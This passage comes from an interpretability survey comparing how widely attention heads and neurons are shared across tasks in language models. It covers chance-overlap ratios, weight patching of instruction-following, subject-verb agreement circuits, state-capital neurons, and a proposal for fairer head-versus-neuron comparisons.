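| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | about 6 | 1.8 | 37 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | about 17 | 3.7 | 26 | 7.0 |

Tasks share roughly 3.5 to 5 times as many heads as chance predicts, and roughly 3.5 to 5.5 times as many neurons. The ratio is higher for neurons in the two Llama models and higher for heads in Qwen. On this measure, there is no consistent sign that heads are more general than neurons.

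The estimate covers only pairs that include addition, and it treats every head or neuron as equally likely to belong to a circuit. Heads were also ranked alongside MLP blocks for the top 10%, whereas neurons were ranked only against each other. A different selection method could change the ratios.

The raw shares still matter when applying a finding from one task to another. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of the heads in the addition circuit also appear in a typical circuit for another task, compared with about 6% of the neurons. Learning what one of those heads does is therefore more likely to be useful for another task than learning what one of the neurons does, even if the difference is no greater than we would expect from the sizes of the units.

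### Transplanting weights between two models

Heads and neurons might also do different jobs, regardless of how many tasks use them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Weight Patching* by comparing base models with versions trained to follow instructions. They gave both versions the same prompt and copied the weights of individual heads or neurons from the trained model into the base model. If the copied weights make the base model behave more like the trained one, they probably contain part of what the training added.

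The six tasks involve instructions about form: avoid commas, include a title, divide the answer into sections, put it in quotation marks, highlight parts of it, or write entirely in English capital letters. The researchers could not judge success by one predicted token, since the model has to follow the instruction throughout its answer. Instead, they computed a direction for each instruction, the average difference in the trained model's residual stream between prompts with and without it, and measured how closely the base model's activations matched that direction.

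Let $F$ be this similarity. A component's score is the share of the gap between the two models that its weights close, averaged over prompts:

$$E(c) = \frac{F_{\text{base with } c \text{ replaced}} - F_{\text{base}}}{F_{\text{trained}} - F_{\text{base}}}$$

If the similarity is 0.2 in the base model and 0.7 in the trained one, and replacing one neuron's weights raises it to 0.25, the score is 0.1.

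Sun and colleagues compared these scores with activation patching from the trained model into the base model. For the capital-letters task in Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching mostly picked out middle-layer heads, along with nearby neurons, while weight patching picked out more neurons in the early layers. Ablating a few of the middle-layer heads severely damaged the model's ability to follow the instruction, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered little of that ability, much less than restoring the early neurons did.

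A second group of neurons, in later layers, also recovered a large part of the behaviour. Sun and colleagues propose that early neurons store what training added about the instruction, middle-layer heads collect and route the resulting signal, and later neurons turn it into output. The important heads attended to the instruction much more than random heads or the corresponding heads in the base model did, which supports the proposed routing role. Ablation and restoration showed a similar division of roles across the six tasks.

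The method may underestimate what heads store. For a neuron, the researchers replaced all its incoming and outgoing weights. For a head, they replaced only the query and output matrices, because several heads in these models can share the same key and value matrices. New information in the key or value matrices therefore wouldn't count towards a head's score. A head that already worked well in the base model would also score close to zero, even if all six tasks depended on it, because its weights barely needed to change.

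The division of labour doesn't make the heads more widely shared than the neurons. Sun and colleagues report limited overlap between tasks among both the top heads and the top neurons. They also restored each task's 2,000 most important early neurons in the base model and measured recovery on all six tasks. Recovery was usually strongest on the task used to select the neurons, with some recovery on the others.

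Errors in ranking the neurons could account for part of the low overlap, since two tasks could use the same neurons and still produce different lists. Testing every neuron exactly would have taken over 25 hours for the smallest model, so the researchers screened them with a gradient-based estimate. The estimate and the exact method agreed on 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in Llama-3.2-3B, but on only about half in the two larger models.

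### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Individual neurons can also serve a wide range of inputs. Arora and colleagues studied this in the Llama 3.1 8B base model using subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has", and the reverse if there is only one secretary. They selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 new pairs.

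One test set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation, to see whether the circuit could still produce the right preference. Another did the same to the neurons inside the circuit, to see whether the preference disappeared. Suppose the right verb normally scores 4 points higher than the wrong one, and the gap falls to zero when every neuron is set to its average. A circuit that preserves 3.8 of the 4 points has a faithfulness of 0.95. With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests.

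The attention heads continued to work normally in these tests, so the 200 neurons don't perform the task alone. The count also includes a neuron once for each position in the sentence where it appears, so the number of distinct neurons may be below 200. For example, neuron 12056 in layer 19 appears at three positions in the circuit for sentences like the one about the secretaries.

Many of these neurons respond to grammar rather than to a topic. Neuron 4140 in layer 17 fires on plural nouns, including English abbreviations such as "EVs" and plural forms in Russian. It is specialised for grammatical number, but it can contribute to sentences about secretaries, athletes or anything else that has a plural, so it would count as widely used if we sorted tasks by subject matter.

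### A neuron that helps to name capitals

Arora and colleagues also traced circuits in the instruction-tuned version of the model as it answered 50 questions about state capitals. One asks, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The search found 257 influential neurons for this question. From these the researchers chose 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

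| Group | Number of neurons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Responds to "capital" in several languages |
| State | 6 | Responds to statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Responds to various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Neuron 3093 in layer 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | Neuron 8079 in layer 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | Promotes words ending in "un" |

Multiplying the neurons' activations by a number between −4 and 4, with one value chosen for each group, changed the model's top answer for every group except "State". When the Texas neurons were suppressed, the model still named a state capital, but not Austin. These neurons therefore influence which state the model uses but do not control whether it gives a capital.

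The labels are less precise than they look. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and a neuron for words ending in "un" is not specific to Austin. The test of the Texas neurons also covers only one question. They might contribute equally to questions about the state's governor or largest river. If so, they would be specialised for Texas and reused for many relations, like the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B.

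Neuron 8079 in layer 23 has a broader role. According to its automatic description, it responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 while the model answered all 50 questions, and measured the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question. Changing this neuron alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state for most questions.

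This neuron can't store the link between Texas and Austin, because it also affects answers about other states. It seems to promote the type of answer the question requires, much as the lexical task heads do when they write "cities" or "companies". It is tied to one relation and reused for every state that relation applies to.

All 50 questions follow the same pattern, so it is unclear how far the reuse extends. Asking for the capital of France would show whether the neuron works for countries. Asking for the largest city in the state containing Dallas would show whether the neuron affects only questions about capitals or any question whose answer is a city.

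### Neurons that the researchers removed by hand

Some neurons are used even more widely. Arora and colleagues found 12 that appeared in the circuits for every dataset in their case studies, at many positions in the text. The datasets covered state capitals, addition, antonyms in nine languages, and what a model infers about its user. The researchers excluded these neurons from the circuits, judging that because they are always active, they provide no useful information about any particular task.

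Removing the most general neurons is reasonable if the goal is to explain how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. But it would bias a comparison between heads and neurons, because the overlap would be counted without those neurons. Induction and previous-token heads would also look less general if researchers excluded every head that mattered in all their tasks.

The addition study shows how a neuron can be specific in content and still serve different tasks. The researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose contribution depended on the last digit of the answer. One of the best detectors of sums ending in 7 was neuron 10436 in layer 28. Its automatic description refers to years such as 2017 and 1797 in text about US presidents and doesn't mention addition. If both descriptions are right, the neuron responds to a final 7 in both arithmetic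 and history.

The antonym results fit the usual contrast better, since the content appears in neurons and the operation in a head. Arora and colleagues found hundreds of neurons that distinguished the language of the prompt and tens that distinguished the word or the scale it belongs to, such as temperature, but none that represented the antonym relation in every prompt. In the same model, Yang and colleagues found a head that writes "opposite" when the task is to give an antonym. The two studies used different prompts and methods, so they can't rule out that a neuron could perform the head's function. For state capitals, a single neuron also affects the operation.

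### All four combinations exist

The evidence includes specialised and widely used examples of both kinds of component:

| | Tied to particular content | Used across different content |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | The French and German neurons in Pythia, the Texas neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | The plural neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, the 12 neurons found in every dataset |
| Heads | The GPT-2 XL head that maps "iPod" to "Apple", the Pythia head that extracts basketball | Previous-token and induction heads, head 18 in layer 15 of Llama-3.2-3B |

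Some components in the same cell are more general than others. The plural neuron works across topics but only for grammatical number, whereas the 12 excluded neurons appeared in very different tasks. The capitals neuron is hard to place in either column because it handles many states but has been tested on only one relation.

The table also can't show how common each combination is, because researchers find components by searching for particular properties. Ranking neurons by how selectively they respond to one language will turn up specialised neurons, and searching for heads that copy random tokens will turn up heads that work on any content. To estimate the proportions, a researcher would have to sample heads and neurons without selecting them for either property.

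### What a fair comparison would need

The simplest improvement would be to compare units of similar size, which in Llama-3.2-3B means comparing each head with a group of about a hundred neurons. The researcher would have to ablate each group as a whole and measure the effect. If a group instead counted as used whenever it contained one important neuron, a task that used a random 1% of neurons would appear to use 63% of the groups.

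Grouping the neurons is harder. Neurons that usually fire together are more likely to share a function than neurons picked at random from the same layer, but choosing them by their activity on the test tasks could bias the comparison. The groups should therefore be based on activity on other text.

Heads and neurons should then go through the same tests on the same tasks. If heads were tested with path patching and neurons with integrated gradients, a difference between the results could come from the methods. The tasks should vary content and operation separately. For example, a model could copy names, copy colours, give the opposites of adjectives and give the opposites of verbs. Components that matter for both copying tasks but not for opposites would be tied to the operation, and those that matter only for names would be tied to the content.

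The chance baseline should account for layers and for how often each unit matters in unrelated tasks. It also helps to know how much two searches for the same task agree, because such searches produced quite different circuits in the study of copying in Pythia. Neuron circuits vary more from prompt to prompt, so repeated searches may agree on them even less.

The researcher could then compare heads and neurons mainly by ablation. For each task, they would remove just enough heads to lower accuracy by, say, 20 points, and separately remove just enough groups of neurons to do the same. If heads are more widely shared, removing them should lower accuracy on the other tasks more than removing the neurons does.
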